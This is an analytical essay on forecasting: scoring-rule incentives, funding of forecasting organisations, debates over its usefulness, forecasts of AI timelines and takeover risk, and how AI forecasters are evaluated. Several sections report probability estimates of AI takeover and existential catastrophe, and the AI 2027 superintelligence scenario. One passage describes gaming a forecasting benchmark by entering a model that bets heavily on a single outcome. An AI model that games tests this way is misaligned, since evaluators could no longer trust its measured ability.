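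Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus's ten leading forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten said he commented less after realising that sharing hurt him. Sempere and Lawsen feared that higher stakes would lead to deception, and gave an example from PredictIt. In 2017 an obscure pollster reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, and the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before partly recovering.

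A platform could instead reward each forecaster for improving the group's forecast as well as their own. This works only if the score directly determines the payment, so the organisers can't fix the prize fund in advance, which funders tend to dislike. The platforms already had some protection. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Good Judgment Open and Metaculus knew about the problem and did not reward relative accuracy alone. Sempere and Lawsen agreed that both had healthy communities that disapproved of winning at other people's expense.

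### When 10% should be reported as 74%

The paper's most serious finding concerns Good Judgment Open, which averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of a question. Suppose a question stays open for a year, but the event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and otherwise will not happen. A forecaster reports some probability *x* for the first two weeks and 0% from then on.

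If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up her whole score, (1 − *x*)². If it does not, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, so reporting *x* adds (2/52)*x*² to her score. Her expected score is therefore 0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9(2/52)*x*², which is lowest when *x* is about 74%. Honestly reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, while reporting 74% gives 0.026.

Weighting each score by the share of the planned period that has passed fixes this. Two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the best forecast to report is again 10%. Metaculus already did this, although new users were often surprised by how few points they earned when a question closed early.

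Sempere and Lawsen overstate their most extreme case. They calculate that someone who believes an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question should report 99.86%. Their own formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%. They have little evidence that forecasts are distorted this way in practice. They cite a single question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where forecasts started out suspiciously high, and they did not think anyone was exaggerating on purpose.

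Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the IARPA competition, but that the other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that the private platform Superforecasters use has a sound scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen thought that Tetlock's team would have won anyway, because its lead was much larger than any advantage they could attribute to the scoring. CSET-Foretell had the same flaw, so Samotsvety's winning margin there is an imperfect measure of its skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites the paper in its discussion of testing AI forecasters.

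### Following the money

Fixing the scores would not make anyone use the forecasts. Sempere (2022), in *Tracking the money flows in forecasting*, turned to the value of forecasting organisations and put a rough price on most of the 27 he listed. They included:

| Organisation | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flutter, owner of Betfair | $20 billion | Stock-market value |
| Kalshi | $30 million | Venture capital raised |
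| Metaculus | $6 million | Grants received |
| Polymarket | $4 million | Venture capital raised |
| INFER | $2 million a year | Estimated grants |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $780,000 | Grants received |
| Samotsvety | $200,000 to $5 million | Sempere's guess at its value |

These amounts measure different things, and Sempere warned that money raised is not the same as value created. He defended the exercise as quick and thought money was at least a hard-to-fake signal. He also disclosed that he worked for the institute and belonged to Samotsvety.

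Sempere estimated the benefit itself only for Epoch, a group that studies AI progress. Open Philanthropy had given away about $80 million in 2021 to reduce risks from AI, and had granted Epoch about $2 million. He reasoned that if Epoch's research improved decisions about that $80 million by 5%, it was worth $4 million a year. By this arithmetic, forecasting could be worth more than it costs, but the 5% was only an assumption.

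In the February 2022 issue, when the FTX Foundation was preparing to spend heavily on forecasting, Sempere hoped it would choose small, quick and experimental projects. He thought paying forecasters well would be a good sign, giving money to Tetlock's collaborators a bad one, and working with large bureaucracies a worse one. He argued that funders should explore because forecasting was not yet as useful as it could be, but he accepted that large, conventional projects had a place.

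INFER was the sort of project he had doubts about. Its parent organisation, a laboratory at the University of Maryland, had received about $8 million from Open Philanthropy, to spend over two years on two platforms. In *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* Sempere wrote that he could not see where it was going. After Metaculus received $5.5 million, he had noticed it hiring people and holding more contests. Manifold had built its whole site on about $1 million. INFER, meanwhile, was offering $5,250 in a tournament. (In *Forecasting newsletter September 2022* he had still recommended it to students, because it let them forecast in teams.)

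He suggested several innocent explanations. INFER's reports might be expensive, the university might take a large share, or the staff might be spending slowly. INFER was also planning an internal site for the whole US government, which could cost a lot. He asked for "a bill of how much was spent where".

The request was fair, but his way of judging INFER put it at a disadvantage. He was looking for new hires and contests, which outsiders can easily see, while INFER was trying to influence officials, who rarely announce that a forecast has changed their minds.

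### The Cassandra problem

In his 2022 survey, Sempere saw three ways forecasting could be useful. It could give customers something they want (such as a bet or insurance), produce public probabilities that put pressure on leaders, or supply tools for decision-makers. He was most optimistic about the tools. By December 2025, in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, he was using the term "Cassandra problem" for the gap between making accurate forecasts and getting people to use them.

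People sometimes act on forecasts. Sempere's February 2022 issue quotes a Metaculus user who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February, eleven days before Russia's full-scale invasion, and gave the site's estimates all the credit. But this person had sought out a forecast and could act on it alone, whereas a ministry or company has to get many people to agree, some of whom may lose from the decision.

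In the same editorial, Sempere proposed $10,000 a year per project, so $8 million would support 800 projects for a year. Small grants would let funders try many tools and drop the failures cheaply. They would help less with the Cassandra problem, because a good tool is useful only if someone with authority wants to use it. Sempere's answer was to send his readers to promising projects, but most of these few thousand forecasting enthusiasts don't make the decisions he hoped to improve.

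In April 2026 Sempere suggested that financial markets handle this better. A prediction market settles on a known date but is hard to connect to real decisions, so it risks becoming a casino. An investor who buys a stake in a new company is also forecasting that the founder will succeed, and the money helps the founder do so. This describes investment well, but it helps only with things that people can own, which a government's response to a pandemic is not.

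### A large funder withdraws

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving was still expanding its support for forecasting. Its *Request for Proposals* offered a total of $8 million to $10 million for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning. The funder expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million and aimed to answer applicants within six to eight weeks. Sempere wanted $10,000 grants within a week, but he told his readers in December that even a half-hearted application was probably worth the effort.

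Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, so forecasting projects must now compete for funding with other ways of reducing the same risks. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice.

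### The dispute of 2026

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, was glad the fund closed. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that it had not clearly improved decisions. He contrasted this with work on other causes that had freed hens from cages or saved lives from malaria. He argued that forecasters, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. He thought forecasting had been a reasonable bet at first, but that funders who make risky bets have to stop funding the ones that fail. He suspected that the funding continued because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture. He also warned that forecasting wastes people's time because it is an enjoyable game that feels like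 useful work.

His total is rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions he attributed to it, and he accepted the correction. Sempere's 2022 list had also credited it with $2 million, from an FTX fund that collapsed days later. But the sums were still large. Another commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 alone at $15.9 million.

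Some people who replied described practical uses. A researcher at the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects academics' predictions of study results, uses forecasts to work out how many participants an experiment needs. A grant-maker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, shared much of Abramovitch's scepticism and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He thought the benefit came from the process of forecasting, because people must define the question and make their disagreements explicit before they can agree on a probability. If he is right, funders have spent too much on small gains in accuracy.

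Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which he founded with Tetlock and others. According to Abramovitch, it had received tens of millions of dollars. Rosenberg declared his interest in his reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace, than with malaria charities. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

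His best public example is a tournament on catastrophic risks, in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon be too capable for most existing tests. This helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund better tests. The forecast did affect a decision, but the decision was made by a foundation that was already paying for forecasting. In a later exchange under Abramovitch's post, a reader remarked that little of the defence remained without the parts about AI. Rosenberg agreed that funders should judge the institute mainly on its AI work, and said he shared the confidential evidence with them. That evidence may well satisfy the funders, but outsiders cannot check it.

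The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built the software behind Good Judgment Open and INFER, thought both men had missed the main obstacle. His companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks over twenty years. He wrote that clients cancelled because too few employees took part, or because managers ignored accurate forecasts that would have forced them to admit a mistake or give up some control, but never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He wanted funders to study the rare organisations that do use forecasts, and to find ways for leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision.

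He also mentioned that the newsletter had recently questioned some of the philanthropic grants. He answered that getting forecasts into a federal agency is very expensive, because it takes former senior officials to arrange meetings and many months to agree a contract. This makes INFER's budget more plausible, but it is not the bill that Sempere had asked for in 2022. The founder also has an obvious interest in blaming the customers. Still, his account fits with a complaint from the government side. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former British Treasury official, says that forecasters have refused to learn how bureaucracies work, while funders have spent tens of millions on platforms and reports that hardly any decision-maker reads.

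Sempere's published views overlap with all three. Like Abramovitch, he sees few results from large grants and thinks prediction markets may turn into casinos, but he wants funders to spend differently rather than stop. He agrees with Rosenberg that forecasts can guide important decisions. In 2022 he expected Tetlock's work on existential risk to do so, though he also hoped new money would go elsewhere. He is closest to the founder of Cultivate Labs, who describes, from inside a company, the Cassandra problem of forecasts being ignored.

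Sempere is not a neutral judge of any of this. Coefficient Giving sponsored the newsletter, grants paid for his research at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and he did work for the FTX Foundation that went to waste when the foundation collapsed. The small, fast grants he recommends would suit the kind of projects he and his friends start. But in 2022, years before his own grant ended, he was asking what INFER had done with its money, so his criticism of large grants is more than a reaction to losing one.

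## Forecasts about AI

Rosenberg defended forecasting research largely with arguments about AI. Samotsvety had been publishing forecasts about AI since 2022. Sempere contributed to those forecasts and later wrote at length about why they are hard to trust.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) answered five questions, three of them at the FTX Foundation's request. One question was about transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the foundation defined it as AI that transforms the world as deeply as a cheap substitute for all human labour would.

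| Question | All 11 forecasters | The 5 without strong earlier ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI with harmful goals by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

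The first two answers assume that no other catastrophe comes first. Eli Lifland, who started the group with Sempere and Misha Yagudin, dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%, while a simple average of the two forecasts is 30%.

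The 25% for a takeover was hardly a shared view, since one member gave 3% and another 91.5%. Lifland reported the group of five separately because he worried about in-group bias. These five thought transformative AI was slightly more likely than the whole group did, but disaster much less likely. They seem to have doubted that AI would be dangerous more than they doubted that it would be transformative, although five people are a very small sample.

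*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), which Epoch requested in January 2023, reported average forecasts from eight members of 31% for AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their dates for a 50% chance of AGI averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. Four months earlier, the group had put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%. The members attributed the increase to more time to think, experience with the latest models and less reliance on generic statistical rules. But the definition of AGI had also changed, to a system that could pass for a well-informed human with access to experts while judges tried to unmask it.

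A reader objected that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had transformed the economy, and suggested forecasting economic growth instead. Sempere replied that GDP misses much of the value of things like Wikipedia. Yagudin pointed out that the forecasters had instructions to follow the spirit of the definition. That avoids silly edge cases, but the eight forecasters may have been forecasting slightly different events as a result.

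Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's forecast the best judgement-based one in its review of AI timelines. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks saw only about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The two groups' questions were worded differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Both groups had excellent records, mostly on questions that settled within a year or so.

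### The hurdles of 2023

Later that year, Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explained why good forecasting records might not carry over to forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions, but they can't check a prediction about 2050 for decades. Short-term questions may also teach them rules, such as "Things will change more slowly than you think", that work for the next month but may fail over the next decade.

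Sempere imagined a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In each year without the catastrophe, a forecaster who says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while one who says 0% gets a perfect 0. He wrote that after the average wait of 50 years, the first forecaster would have the worse record. On the Brier score, this is true only until the catastrophe happens. If it happens in the fiftieth year, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the first forecaster finishes slightly ahead.

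Nobody had yet tied AI questions to decisions, an early version of the Cassandra problem. Metaculus opened its AI tournament by asking how many papers on language processing would be published by 2030. Sempere would have preferred to ask whether particular lines of safety research would succeed, though he admitted that such questions are harder to word well.

Questions about AI were hard to word. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI, and even computing power per dollar is hard to define. If Nvidia and Microsoft invest $1 billion in a company that pays it back to them for chips and data centres, it is unclear how much the company really paid for computing power. Forecasters can combine several overlapping questions into an index, but this is expensive and the forecasting is dull.

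Many of the most important questions also resolve too late to help. A prize for correctly predicting that AI will go well matters little to someone who would then be extremely rich, so the prize encourages pessimistic forecasts. Forecasting a high probability of disaster may prompt precautions that prevent it. Forecasters could instead estimate what the risk would be without any precautions in place, but once people take precautions, nobody can check that estimate.

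Sempere's deepest concern about AI forecasting was that the truth might often not be among the possibilities forecasters consider, in which case updating on evidence would not work. Observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years, had failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He also complained of scattered data, unpaid forecasters who spend little time on each question, and projects that end when their founders leave.

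There was little direct evidence on long-range forecasting. Tetlock had found that expert accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In a later study, experts predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, but forecasters can score well on such variables by predicting little change.

Sempere nevertheless concluded that forecasting did "OK" compared with alternatives such as deferring to pundits. He offered funders three strategies. They could pay for better forecasting methods, track explicit hypotheses in the hope of seeing changes six months to two years sooner, or accept what he called a "Faustian bargain" and give the most weight on long-term questions to whoever did best on short-term ones.

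### AI 2027 and the choice of forecasters

In April 2025 Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading companies and develops into superintelligence during 2027. In *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* Sempere called it "pretty neat", but he expected unknown unknowns to make 2030 different from the scenario. Lifland and his co-authors were offering bets, and Sempere encouraged them to make the stakes large and to bet on doom instead of individual benchmarks.

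He also wrote that Lifland and another contributor, Tolga Bilge, expected AI to advance much faster and be much more dangerous than the median top forecaster did. Both had taken part in Samotsvety's AI forecasts. He thought most top forecasters did not expect AI to bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution soon, so choosing people only for their good records in other fields would not lead to this scenario. He added that top forecasters' views are hard to measure because those who are worried about AI are keener to join a project on AI risk.

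The organisers of a survey on AI risk have a great deal of influence over its headline number, because they choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median worried expert put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. The simple average of the two final figures is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

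Sempere suspected that money and publicity widened the imbalance. He asked why some AI projects get polished presentations and national press coverage while others stay on Twitter or Tumblr. He granted that better ideas win more supporters, but thought some ideas also make their supporters more eager to spread them and raise funds. In his view, one "cluster of views" attracted a lot of money, while criticizing it was hard and unrewarding.

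Sempere gave no figures for this, and readers who commented on that issue of the newsletter did not discuss it. Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the area, did pay for some dissent. It funded the published study in which sceptics answered 0.12%, and it was sponsoring the newsletter when Sempere made his complaint there. This does not settle whether worried people found it easier to get grants.

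Lifland and Kokotajlo defend the AI 2027 scenario on the ground that anyone can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they wrote that they had put a lot of effort into making concrete, falsifiable predictions. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

### Capabilities and their effects

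Progress then outran most forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long studied AI timelines, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, succeeding half the time. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

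The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

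The estimate is uncertain and covers one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sempere's prediction about unknown unknowns cannot be proven wrong before 2030, and it was safe because almost any detailed scenario will be wrong somewhere. The first big surprise led the authors to expect the scenario's events sooner. Sempere was probably right that Lifland and Bilge were unusual among top forecasters, but they have been closer to the truth about AI capabilities than the others.

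Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Todd himself had forecast faster progress than most, but he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September. Rosenberg, whose institute collects such forecasts, agreed in 2026 that most forecasters were substantially underestimating capabilities. This counts against the Faustian bargain, because the people with the best short-term records in other fields were among the least accurate about AI. It also fits Sempere's worry that they had learned to expect slow change.

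Forecasts of AI's effects on society have done better. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there has been none. But revenue has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Rosenberg considered the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk less clear than the evidence on capabilities.

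Sempere's claim about most top forecasters concerned AI on the scale of an industrial revolution, so although they underestimated how quickly the technology would advance, they have not yet been wrong about its effects. However, new abilities take time to spread through an economy, so the lack of such effects in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030, and even weaker evidence about Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

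### Releasing money when a forecast rises

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, from early 2026, Sempere considered what people could do with such forecasts. He imagined 100 Polymarket questions on the future of AI, each with $1 million of liquidity. Some would be about the probability of a danger, and others about its probability if some other event happens first, so that people who disagree about the overall risk can still compare its sources. He hoped that prices would correct both those who dismiss AI and those who oversell it.

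Donors could then commit money in advance. A donor might promise $100 million to fund the response if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and agree to release it early if a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Even a donor who thinks the attack will never happen can make this promise, as a hedge against being wrong.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, the donor can estimate how often they will trigger a payment. If many questions start at 1%, about 1% of the events will happen. One in twenty of the questions that reach 5% will end in the event, so at most a fifth of all the questions can reach 5%. By the same reasoning, at most 2% can reach 50%. Because the event will not happen in nineteen out of twenty cases that reach 5%, the first payment should go on cheap preparations. Sempere did not say how to divide the money between the thresholds.

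Low Polymarket prices would be an unreliable trigger. At 4% interest, a contract on an impossible event can still trade at about 7.5% two years before it settles, because betting against it ties up money. Anyone hoping for some of the $100 million would also have a reason to buy contracts until the price crossed 5%. Requiring the price to stay high for several weeks would make this more expensive.

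Sempere also worried that organisers could turn forecasts into propaganda by writing leading questions or inviting sympathetic forecasters. He thought useful foresight might extend only a few years in geopolitics, and less in AI. Defenders who prepare against biological weapons may push an attacker towards something else. He therefore wanted funders to pay for rapid response to emergencies nobody had anticipated, as well as prevention. Sentinel would be an obvious candidate for such funding. He did not think Polymarket was the most efficient use of $100 million, and would rather have strengthened several small forecasting organisations.

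### Bets that nobody can collect

A reader of the essay asked why anyone would bet real money on a disaster that kills both parties and destroys the market. Suppose traders see a 12% chance that the world's population will fall sharply: a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of a disaster that most people survive. Holders of "yes" contracts could spend their winnings only in the 2% case, and holders of "no" contracts only in the other 88%. Traders who care about spending their winnings will price "yes" at 2/(2 + 88), or about 2.2%, well below the 12% chance they see.

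The objection doesn't apply to questions where the winners will be alive and a working exchange can pay them, such as questions about cyberattack damage, new laws, company revenues and whether a test will find a dangerous ability in a model. Such questions can give some warning of worse events, but perhaps not much. In the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

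Two people can bet on human extinction through a private loan, even though nobody could collect after it happened. A sceptic pays a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if both are alive. Sempere's advice to the AI 2027 team to bet on doom would make sense under this arrangement, but the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay. A panel like Samotsvety can also estimate the chance of extinction without betting, though nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened.

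### What 2040 will be "at least as wacky as"

By April 2026 Sempere thought people spent too much time on whether AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2030. He found it easier to assume that existing technologies spread and describe a world that 2040 will be "at least as wacky as". In that world, language models do a big chunk of today's intellectual work, an ageing Europe has robot helpers, biochemists use AI tools throughout their field, and the US government has much more powerful surveillance and analysis software. He then asked whether Americans would get a basic income and what would happen to countries without their own AI.

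This avoids arguments over the definition of AGI and gives people something to plan for. But it is closer to a scenario than to a probability forecast, and in 2023 Sempere had warned that scenario planning could depend even more on assuming that one knows what form events will take. The minimum can also be too high if technologies spread slowly. He was unsure that Waymo's driverless taxis would do well outside the United States, because roads elsewhere are worse.

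### AI systems as forecasters

Sempere was also waiting for AI to take over forecasting. In *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, he wrote that "some startup automating human forecasting away" kept being a couple of months away. Eight months earlier, he had noticed that the AI search company Perplexity could make rough numerical estimates, but found them "still a bit off".

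AI forecasters are hard to evaluate. In *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025*, Sempere passed on two warnings from the 2025 paper on evaluation pitfalls that cites his work with Lawsen. The first is about temporal leakage. Researchers often test models on past events because the answers are already known, but those answers may be in a model's training data or in search results published later, in which case the test overstates the model's ability to forecast.

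The second is that a top benchmark score may come from gaming the test. If fifty questions all depend on one election, a developer can enter a model that bets heavily on one candidate and hope to top the leaderboard. Sempere and Lawsen had found the same problem in human tournaments with prizes for the top few.

Questions about the future avoid most leakage. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench ranks models on such questions and compares them with humans. Prophet Arena, which Sempere thought "neat", tests models against prediction markets. A model that copies the market price will do about as well as the market, so the comparison is informative only if the model adds something to the price. When Sempere linked to a claim that AI had beaten ForecastBench's forecasters, he cautioned that those forecasters might not have had strong incentives.

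Early in 2026, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.102, and the superforecasters' median was 0.085. The institute projected that models would catch up in January 2027, and said its tests probably understated what they could do with better tools. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objected that the superforecasters' answers were two years old and that the newer models had answered entirely different questions. Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score depends on how uncertain the events are, so an easier set of questions could produce or hide a gap of 0.017. Organisers can adjust for difficulty only indirectly.

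Hatch runs Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and is also building AI tools. He had invited the leading AI companies to a contest in which everyone would forecast the same questions at the same time, and none had accepted. Such a contest would be better evidence than another leaderboard. Until someone holds one, neither the superforecasters' lead nor the claim that AI has overtaken them is proven.

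Hatch also argued that writing a good question is often a large part of the work, and leaderboards do not measure it. METR's November tests included a similar task, in which models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Developers have made the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer immediately. Forecasting questions do eventually get a clear answer, so AI may take over estimating probabilities well before it takes over choosing what to ask.
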